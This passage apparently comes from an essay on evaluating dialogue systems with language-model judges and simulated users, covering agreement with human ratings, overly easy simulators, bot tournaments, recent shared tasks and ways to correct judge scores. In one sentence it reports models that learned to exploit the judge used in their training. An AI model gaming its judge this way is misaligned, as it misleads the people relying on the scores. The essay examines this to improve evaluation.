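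The document results are much weaker than 0.70 suggests. People gave seven of the nine assistants average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, and rated only two small Phi-3 models clearly lower. If people ranked all six Phi-3 groups last, a judge that gave those groups low scores and all the others the same score would have a correlation of about 0.72. Across the nine assistants' averages, the simulator's Pearson correlation with people was 0.93, because it gave much lower scores where people did, but its Spearman correlation was only 0.37. It apparently separated the weak systems from the rest but couldn't rank the other seven. People may not have been able to rank those either, since their ratings were so close.

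The profiles may also have helped in a way that wouldn't carry over to a new system. GPT-4o wrote each profile from the conversation the user then rated, so a profile that mentions frustration could reveal that the conversation had gone badly. A fairer test would use a profile from one conversation to predict the same person's rating of another.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares simulators trained to produce ratings against simulators that were only prompted, using the same conversations for both. At every model size, the trained simulators' ratings followed the real users' ratings more closely.

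### Where simulated users are too easy

Zhou and colleagues had human participants and 31 simulators work through the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. Simulators tended to give all the details at once and to stay polite. GPT-4o, for instance, was polite in 49 per cent of its turns, compared with 15 per cent for people, and wrote short messages in 1 per cent of its turns, compared with 29 per cent for people. More capable models weren't consistently more realistic. Asking GPT-5-mini to behave more like the real participants made some of its habits more realistic but made it less like them overall.

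These success rates come from an automatic check of the database. The participants considered the task a success in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the check marked as failures. Zhou and colleagues take this as a weakness of the check, which can't recognise a valid alternative solution or a correct refusal. But some participants probably thought they had succeeded when they hadn't, as DSTC9's workers often did.

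The choice of simulator also affects the agent's success rate. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9 per cent with Sonnet 4.5. If a track switched simulators between editions, its organisers could mistake a change like this for progress.

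The same researchers had people try 18 of the tasks, chosen to cover six levels of difficulty in simulation. On tasks where the agent had failed all five times with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people in the United States. Part of that gap comes from how the tasks were selected, because an agent with a true success rate of 20 per cent on a task will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time. Selection can't explain the opposite gap on tasks with 60 per cent success in simulation, where the agent succeeded only 39.0 per cent of the time with people, but there were only three such tasks.

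The simulator was a better substitute for speakers of Standard American English than for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded on 50.6 per cent of tasks from the first group and 39.4 per cent from the second. The average gap between simulated and human success at each difficulty level was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Using a single simulator would hide this difference between users.

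Simulators also differ from people in how they respond to disagreement. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) has simulators write the user's next message in real chat logs. Whether the assistant had challenged the user's opinion affected one GPT simulator's objections far less than it affected real users' objections. That simulator tended to repeat the request. Another GPT model and two Claude models behaved more like real users, and limiting what the first simulator was supposed to know also made it more realistic.

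I expect simulators to rank some systems wrongly, because an agent that copes badly with vague or impatient people gains more from an easy customer than one that copes well. The evidence above doesn't prove this, since Zhou and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues each used one main agent, and an easy customer may help all agents equally.

### Bots that talk to each other

A track can also have the competing systems talk to each other instead of to a simulated user. In *ChatMatch*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) ran a tournament of seven chatbots. Each pair played two games of 100 exchanges, with each bot starting one. A program scored both bots on seven qualities, using simple rules such as counting questions or detecting repeated lines. For each quality, the bot that did better got a point.

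The tournament's final order had a Kendall correlation of 0.81 with a human ranking, so two of the 21 pairs of bots were in the wrong order. The tournament took three minutes, while a human judge needed about 90. Four judges agreed with one another at 0.63, so the tournament did very well by that standard. But Yang and colleagues chose the settings by trial and error, apparently on the same seven bots, and found that the method worked less well on bots of similar quality.

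Conversations between two bots can also reward behavior that would annoy a person. One of the seven qualities was the number of questions asked, and annotators complained that Hugging Face's ConvAI2 system asked too many. Conversations between bots also don't show whether a person would get bored over 100 exchanges.

### Shared tasks in 2025 and 2026

*The ICASSP 2026 HumDial Challenge* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for spoken dialogue systems that combined scores from a language model and human raters in one ranking. In its track on emotional intelligence, the model Qwen3-Omni-30B scored how well systems followed and explained a speaker's emotions and how empathetic their words were. Twenty trained raters scored how natural and emotionally appropriate the voice sounded. The model's scores and the raters' scores each counted for half of the final score, and the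 table lists them separately, both out of 5.

| Entry | Judge's half | People's half | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleAI | 4.75 | 3.79 | 4.27 |
| NJU-TencentHY | 4.79 | 3.70 | 4.24 |
| BJTU_Unisound_team | 4.61 | 3.81 | 4.21 |
| SenseDialog | 4.42 | 3.71 | 4.06 |
| HDTLAB | 4.30 | 3.43 | 3.86 |
| IUSpeech | 2.88 | 3.27 | 3.07 |
| Lingcon insight | 2.73 | 3.09 | 2.91 |
| Baseline | 2.69 | 2.96 | 2.82 |

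The two halves have a Spearman correlation of 0.83, but they agree only on the weaker entries. Among the top four, the correlation is −0.4. Four entries are too few to conclude much from that, and the judge and the raters were assessing different things.

The equal weights are more of a problem because the judge's scores span 2.1 points and the human scores only 0.9, which gave the judge's scores much more influence on the ranking. BJTU_Unisound_team had the best human scores but finished third. Organisers who want equal influence need to rescale both sets of scores to the same spread before adding them.

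The iKAT track, which tests conversational search systems that adapt to the user, has moved further towards automation. In 2025 it introduced a task in which a hidden language model played the user, according to *CFDA & CLIP at TREC iKAT 2025* (2025). For the next edition, described in *RALI@iKAT 2026* (2026), the organisers reused 15 conversation topics and varied the simulated user's patience and command of the language. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 5. If the score was high enough, the simulator moved on to its next need. Otherwise, it complained and rephrased.

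In this design, the judge's decisions affect the conversation. If it wrongly accepts an answer, the simulated user moves on, and the system never has to correct its mistake. Human evaluation was still under way in October 2026, so nobody yet knew how well the judge's scores matched human ratings. *CIR at iKAT SCAI 2026* (2026) reports judge scores of around 3 out of 5 for how well one team's systems took the initiative, but these scores are hard to interpret without human ratings of the same conversations.

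### Whether to replace people

The case for replacing human raters is strongest when language models are compared with the human ratings that tracks actually get. DSTC9's raters may hardly have agreed with one another, and in Kumar and colleagues' study Gemini was closer to the experts than crowd workers were. A simulated conversation in *SimulatorArena* cost about 10 cents, compared with $5.33 to $6.50 for a human one, so organisers could afford about 60 times as many. They could also test every system with the same simulated users and repeat the test a year later, which isn't possible with volunteers.

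But a larger sample can't remove a judge's bias towards one system. The Mistral and DeepSeek results show that such biases occur, and organisers can't detect them without human ratings. A judge that was accurate on last year's systems may also overrate a new one because of its style.

Competition makes this worse, because teams can tune their systems to score well with a known judge. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) gives examples of models that learned to exploit the judge used in their training. Ratings from its strongest judge, Claude Opus 4.5, had a correlation with human ratings of only 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style, even after extensive work on the prompt.

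I find the case against replacing human raters with language models more convincing for a final ranking, where one misjudged system can change the winner. The objection matters less when a team compares versions of its own system, because the model's biases will often affect them all alike.

### Correcting many judge scores with a few human ones

Zhou and colleagues suggest testing agents widely with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases. Researchers should report whether the agents rank in the same order with people as with simulators. They can also use human ratings to correct the language model judge's scores directly.

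Züfle and colleagues recommend rescaling a judge's scores with 32 conversations that people have already rated:

rescaled score = human mean + (human SD / judge SD) × (judge score − judge mean)

The means and standard deviations (SD) come from those 32 conversations. Suppose people gave them an average of 6.0 with an SD of 1.5, and the judge gave 8.0 with an SD of 1.0. If the judge then gives chatbot A an average of 8.4 and chatbot B 8.2, the rescaled averages are 6.6 and 6.3.

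On the flight calls, this kind of rescaling brought different judges' scores for overall success about five times closer together. But it can't change the order of a judge's scores or make a poor judge accurate, since even random scores can have the right mean and spread.

To correct a bias towards one chatbot, organisers need human ratings for each. Suppose people also rate 100 randomly chosen conversations per chatbot.

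| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled judge average, all conversations | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| Rescaled judge average, the 100 rated ones | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Human average, the same 100 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Correction (human − judge) | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Corrected average | 6.0 | 6.5 |

B now leads by 0.5 points. With thousands of judged conversations, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the correction. If human and rescaled judge scores both have an SD of 1.5 and correlate at r within each chatbot, the difference between them has an SD of

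1.5 × √(2(1 − r))

At r = 0.5 that is 1.5, and the standard error of B's lead is 1.5 × √(2/100) = 0.21. The lead is probably real, but the 100 human ratings alone would have given the same lead with the same standard error, so the judge adds nothing. When r is below 0.5, including the judge's scores makes the estimate worse.

Gao and colleagues prevent this by using λ to give the judge's scores less weight. With this weighting, a judge would reduce the number of human ratings needed by a fraction of about r², where r is its correlation with human scores. Züfle and colleagues' best judge reached a correlation of 0.32 on single conversations, which would mean about 10 per cent fewer human ratings. A correlation of 0.8 would mean 64 per cent fewer.

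Organisers could also use model judges to choose which conversations people read. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents*, the two judges chose the same winner in 74 per cent of pairs. Excluding ties called by the judges or the annotator, people agreed with that choice 83 per cent of the time. People could concentrate on the other 26 per cent of pairs, but they would still have to read a random sample of those on which the judges agree, because a bias shared by both judges would show up only there.
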